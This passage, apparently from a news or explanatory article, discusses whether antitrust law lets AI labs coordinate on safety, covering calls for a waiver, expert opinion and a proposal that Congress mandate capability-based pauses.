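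Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on AI companies working together. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A broad exemption could let the largest labs use safety as an excuse to protect their profits, a danger Felstead also recognised.

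He thought the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of ability. Labs that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. US stock exchanges already have this kind of legal protection, because the SEC can require them to act together. The NSA's request to pause cryptography research may also have carried less antitrust risk than a private agreement, since each lab could respond to the government without promising its competitors anything.
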